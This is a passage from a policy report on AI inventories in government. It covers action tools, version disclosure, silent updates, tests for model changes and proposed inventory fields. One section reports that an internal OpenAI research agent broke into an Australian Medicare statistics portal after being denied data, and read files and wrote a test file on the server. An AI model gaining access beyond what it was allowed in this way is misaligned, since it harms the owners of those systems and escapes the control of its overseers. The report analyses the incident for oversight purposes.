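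An organisation can slow this growth by tying permissions to its inventory. Australia's health department restricts AI tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot to approved use cases in its own register, according to a statement that ANU Cybernetics reproduces. Staff would presumably need a new approval to use Copilot for anything else, which would give the department a reason to keep the register current. But the rule applies to purposes, so a tool could gain a connector without breaking it, as long as staff still used the tool only for its approved purpose.

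### Counting tools that act

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 to find out what agents can do. Stein used a language model to sort them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Fourteen people checked samples of 100 tools each and agreed with the model's classification 81% of the time.

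| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users download action tools far more. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Among servers from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%, so hobbyists' experiments do not explain the trend. Much of the increase came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can act.

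These figures have two weaknesses as measures of what agents do. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not that an agent ever used it, and Stein suggests the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Download figures were available only for whole servers, so Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with twenty action tools therefore counts twenty times as much as a server with a single tool for reading, and part of the rise could come from the popularity of a few large servers. The first weakness matters less for actuation access, because an agent can use an installed tool even if it hasn't yet.

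The figures are of little use for understanding public offices. Software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads, while health care, public safety, regulatory enforcement and several other fields together make up about 1%. The data also exclude the private tools that organisations build for their own systems, and a benefits agency's connection to its case files would probably be one of these.

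Most action tools support work with moderate stakes, such as editing files. Even in occupations where mistakes are serious, the tools tend to help with the safer tasks. For instance, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of public servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring, which can alert a regulator to a trend without requiring any organisation to fill in a form, but can't show which bank or agency has given an agent the ability to make payments.

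That information would have to come from the organisations themselves, and researchers have collected little of it. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. It found that 68% deploy agents restrictively, typically allowing at most ten steps before a person intervenes. This limits the agents' autonomy, but the result doesn't show whether the ten steps are searches or payments. A study of Perplexity's Comet browser agent listed the websites the agent visited most, but not what users allowed it to do there.

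### The security authorisation

The question on the US form that comes closest to covering actuation access is the one about security authorisation, known as an authority to operate. Before an official grants one, security staff normally document who and what can log in to the system and which other systems it connects to. An agency's files may therefore already contain much of what an assessor wants to know, but the inventory includes only the answer on authorisation and, for some entries, the name of the authorised system.

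Agencies often leave even that question unanswered. Das and colleagues found that 46.2% of the entries required to answer it did so in 2024, and 46.0% in 2025. As with other questions, the overall rate was stable while individual agencies changed in opposite directions. Among matched uses, the Justice Department supplied 105 of the 110 new answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 of the 89 that disappeared.

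The Department of the Interior's answers about security approval were mostly "yes" in 2024 (75.4%) and mostly "no" in 2025 (88.4%), and 52 matched uses switched from "yes" to "no". Das and colleagues could not tell whether the department had changed its process or had interpreted the question differently. It seems unlikely that 52 systems lost their security approval in one year, so a new interpretation seems more likely. Perhaps officials first counted the approval of the larger system that an AI tool ran on, and later counted only approvals for the tool itself.

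Both readings are reasonable, so either answer is hard to use. If the benefits agency's records agent runs inside a case management system that was already authorised, a "yes" could refer to a security review that predates the agent. A "no" could mean that the system's approval covers the agent, or that nobody has reviewed it. If the search tool runs inside the same system, the agency could give the same answer for it and the agent.

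The name of the authorised system is more useful. Of the 231 matched uses that required a name in both years, 212 had one. The name doesn't show what the AI can change, but an auditor or a congressional committee can use it to identify which security file to request.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent made an unauthorized change on an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public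 data. The service is a public portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

OpenAI later told the agency by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept a way to get back in. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information the agent took has since become public.

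The government learned of the breach almost three months later.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
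| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, including 29 days after it had documented the incident. The government then took nine days to pass the news from one agency to its own leaders. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but did not suit this new kind of incident. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. In November the prime minister,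 Anthony Albanese, accepted all the recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News reports that companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" and could face financial penalties.

Services Australia could not have learned of this risk from the usual kind of inventory. Its *How we use Artificial Intelligence* mentions tools that check uploaded documents for missing pages and tools that analyse customer feedback, all of which the agency runs itself. The agent belonged to a company on another continent, and the portal would have had no reason to appear on a list of AI. An inventory can help an agency work out what its own AI could damage, but Services Australia needed to know which other organisations' AI could damage its systems.

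A list of OpenAI's deployed products would not have covered the agent either, because the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). California requires summaries on internal use, but they cover only catastrophic risks.

If OpenAI had published a broader record, stating that its internal research agents could browse the open web and lacked some of the safeguards on public models, organisations with websites might have had a general warning, but none could have learned from it that this portal was at risk. The record would also have understated the agent's access, because it would have listed only permission to read web pages, whereas the agent created a file on a government server.

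That gap limits what we can learn by asking about actuation access, because an organisation can report only the access it has granted. For an office agent with a narrow account on a well-maintained system, the granted access may be close to what the agent can actually do. A capable agent on the open internet may be able to do considerably more, depending on how well other people have secured their systems. The Australian review therefore recommends reducing old technology and limiting which government systems face the internet. OpenAI found the breach only by going back over records of what its agents had done across billions of training and evaluation runs.

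## How often the system changes and whether anyone can tell

Officials describe a system as it is when they fill in the form. The agency usually decides whether to grant new permissions, so it could in principle keep the permissions listed in the entry current. Suppliers control many other parts of the system and can change them without telling the agency. An assessor needs to know how often the system is updated to judge how long an entry or a test result stays useful.

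### What can change under one name

The table shows how changes under an unchanged name could affect the benefits agency's records agent.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further | It reads an ambiguous letter differently |
| Numerical precision | The host stores the weights with fewer digits to save computing power (quantization) | It makes more mistakes on long files |
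| System prompt | Someone rewrites the standing instructions | It starts changing claim statuses that it used to leave to staff |
| Filters | The host tightens a safety filter | It refuses to summarise a file that describes domestic abuse |
| Retrieval | The agency adds old policy manuals to the documents it searches | It applies an expired rule |
| Tools | The supplier adds an email connector | It can write to claimants |
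| Routing | The host sends simple-looking requests to a cheaper model | It treats two similar files differently |

Some of these changes have caused trouble without a new model release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates modified the system prompt for xAI's Grok on the social network X. In the same year, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

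An official who had named the model and version correctly would not have needed to change the entry in either case. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that legal disclosure rules similarly apply mostly to the model's weights, while many changes happen in the software around it.

### What developers disclose about versions

A silent update is a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders have enough information to notice one. They scored nine developers whose models other software can call through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Replicate, which run models from several developers.

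The 29 questions for developers covered version names, change logs, chatbots, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. There were four separate questions for hosts. One author scored everything from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, each with a source, a date and a quotation. The other author checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the companies again, so it is unknown how often two raters would agree. Where all nine developers got zero, the researchers looked for a counterexample before accepting the result.

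| What the researchers looked for | Developers that have it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Version names or dates in the model identifiers | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to tie a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
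| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 |

Developers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23. Meta scored lowest, with 8, partly because its API was behind a waiting list for some of the study.

OpenAI published a forty-page system card for GPT-5 with safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't specify which snapshot OpenAI tested. So even if Britain's business department had entered a dated name for its chatbot's model instead of "GPT-5", a reader could not have matched it to the safety scores with certainty.

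Anthropic came closest to closing this gap. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company evaluated the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. But some results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards, so not all the results describe the released model.

The zero for tying a response to an evaluation reflects a demanding standard. An API response normally includes a model name supplied by the provider, but outsiders can't check that the weights, system prompt and filters match what the provider tested. Most readers of an inventory could make do with a truthful name, so the more serious findings for them are that only two developers list the snapshot behind each alias and only one names the snapshot it evaluated. The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how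 often silent updates happen.

Change logs supply only some of the missing information. Eight of the nine developers keep one, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and two flag changes that matter for safety. None of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses which model snapshot it runs. So a US agency that gives staff a chatbot and lists it by name on OMB's commercial form could not look up the version even if the form asked for it.

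The host is another source of uncertainty. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can respond differently on each. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

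A host can identify exactly what it runs. Replicate, for example, labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file, even slightly. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes. An evaluator can therefore record the hash during a test, and an agency can later check that it is using an identical copy. The agency still has to trust that Replicate runs the file it names, and the hash doesn't cover documents or permissions that the agency adds. Even so, an official could copy the hash into an inventory in a few seconds, and it would identify the model more precisely than any field on the existing forms.

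### How quickly an entry goes out of date

DeepSeek's alias for its general model, "deepseek-chat", pointed to ten successive releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Suppose an inventory listed the exact version behind the alias. If changes occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per month, the chance that the entry is still right after t months is exp(−λt). Here λ is 10/19, or a little over one change every two months, so the chance is exp(−30/19), about 21%, after three months and exp(−120/19), about 0.2%, after twelve.

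The actual dates were less regular. In DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the gaps between the ten releases range from 7 to 150 days. An inventory entry written on a random day between the first release, on 17 May 2024, and the last, on 1 December 2025, had about an 11% chance of still being right three months later, and no chance after five months. Assuming a constant rate therefore somewhat overstates the chance that an entry is still right in this case.

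DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a date and usually with new test scores, so a reader who knew the alias and the date of an incident could have looked up the version. Inventory entries go out of date sooner when officials identify the model more precisely. An entry that said only "DeepSeek" would have stayed correct through all ten releases, but would have been little use to someone looking for test results.

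Even a version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. An agency that began using "deepseek-v4-flash" when DeepSeek introduced it in April 2026 would have had three models in under five months. DeepSeek retrained the model in July and kept the name. In September it retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, which has a different architecture.

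DeepSeek's alias changes unusually often. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider. Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks, a host of open models, and zero at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

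The next table applies the same formula to several rates. Its first column of results uses 37 days, the time between the deadlines for agencies to send their 2025 US inventory entries to OMB and to post them.

| Case | Changes per year | Still right after 37 days | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's alias | 6.3 | 53% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Fireworks endpoints | 2.2 | 80% | 58% | 11% |
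| All 189 endpoints | 0.86 | 92% | 81% | 42% |
| A system that changes once in five years | 0.2 | 98% | 95% | 82% |

At DeepSeek's rate, almost half the version numbers in such an inventory would be wrong on the day agencies posted them. At the average rate for the 189 endpoints, more than half would be wrong by the time agencies prepared the next inventory a year later. The US form has no question about versions, so these estimates apply only if OMB could add one and did. Without version numbers, readers can't track updates by comparing the yearly releases, because agencies also rewrite answers about systems that may not have changed.

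The OpenAI result suggests that an agency can reduce how often its system changes. The researchers saw no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If each endpoint had changed 0.43 times per year, half the overall average, the chance of seeing no changes would have been about 5%. At least one of the endpoints was a dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI presents as fixed. An agency that uses such a snapshot can leave its inventory entry unchanged until the developer retires the snapshot.

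Many systems in government inventories are older and change far more slowly than a hosted language model. When an agency keeps a statistical score on its own server, the score changes only if staff recalculate it, which takes money, new data and usually another approval. Updating a score for the risk of reoffending, for example, means waiting years to learn who reoffended. Software inside a medical scanner may change only when the manufacturer releases a new version and the hospital installs it. A yearly inventory can describe such systems quite well. Their accuracy can still decline as the people they score change, so an assessor would also want the date of the last test.

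### German inventories without a visible history

Readers of an inventory could follow changes if it required officials to update entries and kept the old versions. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, looked for both features on two German platforms. Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities") covers public administration, and in May 2026 it described 115 active systems and 205 being planned or decommissioned. Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") presents 1,305 projects, mainly from research and industry. Participation is voluntary in the first platform, and the researchers believe it is in the second too.

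As a checklist, they used a 2025 proposal for a German national inventory by A. Lorenz, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published. Lorenz proposed that:

- agencies enter a system within two weeks of putting it into operation;
- the inventory sends them an automatic reminder every four months;
- agencies update the entry whenever the system changes substantially;
- they make a final update within four weeks of taking the system out of service.

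Lorenz also wanted the inventory to timestamp and version all its data. A reader could then see both when a system changed and when an official recorded the change.

Peljto and colleagues could not determine whether either platform does any of this. Neither publishes its deadlines, update duties or review steps, so the researchers marked all four rules "no access", meaning that an outsider cannot check them. They also found it unclear whether either platform keeps earlier versions of entries. Das and colleagues cite the study as showing that the platforms did not version their entries, which is a stronger claim than the study supports. The operators may keep a full history internally, but the public could not use it to check whether an entry changed after an accident.

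Reminders every four months would help with some systems more than others. At the average rate of change for the 189 endpoints, about 75% of version numbers would still be right when the reminder came, but at DeepSeek's rate only about 12% would be. Linking to the developer's change log or taking the version automatically from the running system would work better for models that change that quickly.

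### Testing whether a model is the same

Where providers don't disclose changes, outsiders can look for them in the model's answers. This is harder than it sounds, because a language model can answer the same question in different words each time. A tester has to decide whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this purpose. It works as follows:

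1. The tester chooses a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues mainly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
2. The tester collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted reference, such as published weights on a computer the tester controls, and about as many from the service under test.
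3. The tester compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. From these counts, the tester calculates D = R + S − 2B. R is the average number of matches between two reference answers, S is the average between two answers from the service, and B is the average between one of each.
5. To find out how large D could be by chance, the tester can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two random groups and recalculate D many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

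Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match at 12, then D = 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and there is no sign of a difference. If they match at only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, and the tester would use the shuffles to decide whether 6 is too large to be due to chance.

When the researchers quantized a model or watermarked it (added a hidden statistical pattern to its output that marks the text as machine-written), the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case, but much less often for the mildest form of quantization. It almost always detected when one model replaced another, except within Meta's Llama family, where it could miss about a quarter of the swaps.

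Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They lowered the false alarm rate to 1% and flagged 11 endpoints. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model did. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any technique that could alter a model's output. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the team did not share results with the companies before publication.

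These results are more than two years old and do not describe what the same companies offer now. But they show that customers could get an altered model under the original name, and that an outsider could find this out for very little money.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

At a dollar per audit, checking a model every hour gets expensive. In their study of the 189 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues reduced the cost by sending only the letter "x" and requesting one token in reply, along with the probabilities that the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. Almost any retraining shifts these probabilities slightly, but they also vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over many requests.

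The method works only where the provider returns such probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did. The later study by Chauvin and colleagues removed this requirement by finding short prompts at which a model is almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. With its randomness set to the minimum, the model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates between the two. A tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token.

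Both studies used collections of slightly altered models to measure accuracy. The score in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are based on hourly tests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | What the provider must return | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
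| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Tracking probabilities | One token with probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Undecided prompts | One token | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the later study, which used a different mix of models, so small differences between the scores mean little. The low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict its earlier results, because many of these alterations were far smaller than quantizing a model or swapping it for another.

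Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 live endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one directly, because Together AI's public change log recorded on 29 January 2026 that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a newer one with 14 billion. Eight changes in that time is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. Their study covered only cheap endpoints and a few weeks, so it is weak evidence that changes have become more frequent.

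Nobody outside the companies knows what happened in the other suspected changes. In 2025 the researchers asked four companies about some of the findings. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. One suspected change at another provider seems to have affected only how the software splits text into tokens, which users may never have noticed.

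Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run once a week, would produce 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. That is three times the average number of real changes that Chauvin and colleagues found. A tester can identify most false alarms by repeating the test, since a real change will usually show up again and a chance result usually won't.

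### What outside tests cannot settle

A test for change shows that something is different, but not what or why. Fingerprinting tries to identify the model itself by matching its answers to those of known models. A good fingerprint should still match after small updates that a good change test should detect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) combines fingerprinting with Model Equality Testing to check "shadow APIs", other companies' services that offer access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, one shadow API's answers under the names GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini were statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service. According to the study, passing such a test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

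The agency's own settings can also make a model harder to identify. In *AdaptPrint* (2026), a fingerprint depends on the system prompt, the sampling settings and the question asked, as well as the model. If the benefits agency rewrote its instructions, the fingerprint might change even though the supplier had changed nothing. A safety filter might also block some of the test questions.

Outsiders also have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare it with. They can test whether GPT-5 answers today as it did last month, but not whether it matches the model that OpenAI evaluated before release. Members of the public can question a government chatbot, but they usually can't reach an agency's internal systems, such as the records agent, which requires a login. The agency itself could run the cheap tests every hour and publish the dates of any lasting change. It would need other checks for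 changes to documents and tools, since a new email connector might not affect the model's answers to a test prompt.

Contracts may also limit outside checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine developers could restrict independent testing. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. Cohere also has the highest percentage score in the study, so a company can publish a lot about its models and still restrict outsiders from checking it. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, restrict customers from using their services to build competing products, and a company could try to apply that restriction to a tester. It is far from certain that any of the five would do so to a university or a public auditor. But Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking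 among its concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing and triggers that would oblige companies to disclose a change.

### Approving changes in advance

In the US, manufacturers need the FDA's authorisation to sell many medical devices, and they may have to apply again before making a significant change. This suits devices that rarely change, but a company that retrains its software every few months could spend much of its time on applications.

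The FDA lets companies submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA reviews the plan and the device together. If it authorises both, the company may make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan's steps for data, training, testing, labelling, cybersecurity and deployment. A change that is not in the plan, or that fails its acceptance criteria, needs a new application.

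Suppose a company sells software that measures heart function from ultrasound images. Its plan might allow it to retrain the model twice a year on images from more hospitals and release the new version if it is at least as accurate as the old one on a fixed set of test images, overall and for each type of scanner. If the company also wanted the software to suggest a diagnosis, it would have to apply again.

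RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, with a new section on version control. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, though it rests on a provision of federal law. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that the agency also published a draft in August 2024 that would extend such plans to devices other than AI.

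With a plan like this, an assessor knows in advance which parts of a system may change, what tests a new version must pass and who decides. An old description stays useful for longer because the updated system should still be within the limits the regulator approved.

The approach depends on the FDA's power to keep a device off the market and on the manufacturer's control over when updates are released. Most office software doesn't meet these conditions. No regulator has to approve a benefits agency's records agent, for example, and the agency may receive a new model whenever its supplier chooses. The agency could still write its own plan, with a set of test files that each new version must handle correctly before it may edit real records. To follow that plan, it would need a contract that lets it stay on the old version until the new one has passed.

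## A record that would support monitoring, with its costs and objections

A benefits agency that wrote its own plan for changes would know which version of its records agent had passed the tests, but outsiders wouldn't unless the agency recorded some of those facts in the inventory. Most of the facts already exist in contracts, account settings and logs. However, every extra field takes staff time, and one that officials can't fill in accurately may mislead readers more than a gap would.

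### Four tests for a field

A field is worth adding to a form if it passes four tests:

1. A different answer would change an assessor's estimate of the risk.
2. The organisation that fills in the form can find out the answer.
3. Someone who did not write the answer can check it.
4. The answer stays true until the next update.

Some plausible fields fail the tests. For example, nobody can check whether training is "sufficient". A full list of an agent's tools would pass the first three tests but could be out of date within weeks. The table applies the tests to nine candidate fields.

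| Field | Changes the estimate? | Can the agency know it? | Can someone check it? | Does it stay true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | Indirectly, by linking the entry to incidents and older entries | Yes | Yes, against the operator's list | Yes, if nobody reuses it |
| Model and snapshot | Yes | Only if the supplier tells it | Partly, from a file hash or the supplier's records | Only for a fixed snapshot |
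| Autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the log | Until someone changes a setting |
| Access | Yes | Yes, for the access it has granted | Yes, from the account's permissions | Until someone adds a permission or tool |
| Update cadence | Yes | Partly | Partly, from change logs and outside tests | Usually, as a policy |
| Scale of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the log | Yes, within a range |
| Affected people | Yes | Mostly | Partly, from case records and complaints | Until the purpose changes |
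| Fallback | Yes | Only if staff have tried it | Yes, by a drill | Less so as staff leave |
| Last-verified date | Indirectly, by showing how old the other answers are | Yes | Yes, from a record of the check | Yes |

The other answers are much less useful without the identifier and the date, even though these two don't indicate risk on their own. Autonomy and access are easy to know but can change at any time, so a yearly deadline doesn't suit them.

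### A core, modules and permitted answers

Das and Guha advise against a universal template. They suggest that inventories share core fields, such as a system identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of use and the date of the last update, and add modules on subjects like data, human involvement and appeals.

The core fields should also include the model's name, so that a search for a faulty model covers every entry. A last-verified date would be more useful than a last-updated date, because an official can update an entry to correct a spelling mistake without looking at the system. The answers to two yes-or-no questions could then determine whether an entry needs the other fields. The first is whether the system can change a record, send a message, run code, spend money or move equipment. The second is whether its output plays any part in decisions about individuals, which is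 deliberately broader than the "principal basis" test for high-impact uses.

| Field | Permitted answers | Who supplies the answer | Who can read it | What forces an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | A code, with links to any entry that this one replaced, joined or split from | The inventory's operator | Everyone | A merger, split or retirement |
| Model and snapshot | Developer, family and version or file hash; or an alias, with the version behind it on a given date; or a formula | The developer names the version, the host confirms it and the agency records it | Everyone, with a delay for the exact version if security requires one | A new version, host or numerical precision |
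| Autonomy | For each kind of action: a person approves it first, a person checks it afterwards, or nobody checks it | The agency | Everyone | A change to an approval setting |
| Access | Kinds of access, and the worst direct effect in one sentence | The agency, using the host's list of tools | Kinds and effect: everyone. Accounts and tools: auditors and security staff | A new permission, connector or tool |
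| Update cadence | Who decides, how much notice they give, and known changes in the past 12 months | The developer and the host | Everyone | A new contract or policy; the count changes yearly |
| Scale of use | Outputs per month, in tenfold bands | The agency | Everyone | A move to another band |
| Affected people | Groups, and whether money, health, liberty or legal status is at stake | The agency | Everyone | A new group or purpose |
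| Fallback | How staff would carry on and undo mistakes, and when they last tried | The agency | Summary: everyone. Recovery steps: auditors and security staff | A failed drill, or a year without one |
| Last-verified date | The date on which a named office compared the entry with the running system | The agency | Everyone | Any other change, and every four months if a supplier controls updates |

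Officials also need a way to record why a field is empty. In their US study, Das and colleagues recommend that public files distinguish a missing required answer from a pending update, a requirement that has ended, an answer withheld by law and a question that does not apply. An official should also be able to write "unknown, asked the supplier on 4 November".

The same study recommends a public log of changes to the form itself, and an explanation whenever a use changes risk category. The explanation would give the old and new categories, the office responsible and the evidence, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Canada could adopt some of this when it replaces its first register, which it plans to do by the end of 2026.

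### Events that trigger an update

Instead of leaving each organisation to decide which changes are "substantial", Abraham and Bucknall propose three specific triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Component:** the provider modifies something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, routing, tools or computing budget. It must log the change within a fixed period.
- **Drift:** the system's answers to a large set of fixed prompts shift by more than an agreed amount. The provider must update its documentation, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.
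- **Capability:** benchmark scores pass a threshold, refusals change markedly on a fixed set of safety tests, or a dangerous ability appears for the first time. The provider must evaluate the system again in full.

All three were designed for AI providers under EU law, and their thresholds are only illustrations, but the benefits agency could adapt them. If the supplier added an email connector, the agency would log it within, say, ten working days, the limit China sets for its filings. If the agent began to read ambiguous letters differently, the agency would record the date of the change in the agent's entry and look for the cause. If a new version could write and run its own scripts, the agency would test it again before letting it edit real records.

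Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the agency tests each version on 200 old case files. The current version mishandles four. The new one corrects two of those mistakes but makes ten others, so it mishandles 12. If the versions were equally good, each of the 12 files where only one version makes a mistake would be equally likely to favour either. A split of 10 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 3.9% of the time.

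If the agency investigated whenever this figure fell below 5%, it would delay no more than one harmless update in twenty. Even a model that changed as often as DeepSeek's alias would cause at most one false alarm about every three years, on average. But a version that made eight new mistakes and corrected two would pass, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. A larger set of test files would catch more of these cases but take longer to mark.

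### Bills of materials and agent identifiers

Officials shouldn't have to type every component by hand. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. The software's owner can search the list when someone discovers a flaw in one of those parts. Two widely used formats, CycloneDX from the OWASP Foundation and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, can describe AI models and datasets as well as ordinary code. SPDX also has a field for whether a system can act without human involvement, much like the question OMB dropped.

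The supplier of the records agent could generate such a file with every release, and the inventory could copy the model's version and hash from it. A program comparing the new file with the old one would immediately detect a changed component. But the supplier can list only what it delivers, so the file would omit the agency's own permissions and approval rules.

An inventory identifier covers a whole use, which may involve thousands of separate sessions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers for single instances, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with an AI system could look up information about it, and an investigator would know whom to contact after an incident. If the records agent marked each edit with both identifiers, a caseworker who found a false claim status could trace it to a session and the version running at the time.

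Instance identifiers could also help organisations that never chose to deal with an agent. Services Australia waited almost three months to learn whose agent had entered its Medicare portal. An identifier in the agent's web requests could have pointed to OpenAI much earlier, if staff had noticed the traffic. But an agent that breaks into a server might also omit its identifier or give a false one, so the method works best for agents that behave roughly as their owners intend.

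### The two systems in the new form

Here is how the benefits agency might complete the record for its search tool and its records agent. The details are invented but match the systems described at the start.

| Field | Search tool | Records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assistant that summarises case files and answers staff questions | Assistant that summarises case files and answers staff questions |
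| Identifier | BA-0017 | BA-0018 |
| Model and snapshot | Small language model; fixed copy, file hash on record | Frontier model under an alias; the 14 October version on the date of the check |
| Can it change anything? | No | Yes |
| Does it play a part in decisions about individuals? | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Answers when a caseworker asks | Edits take effect at once; staff check a sample the next day |
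| Access | Reads case files | Reads case files; edits addresses, notes and claim statuses. A status change can stop payments |
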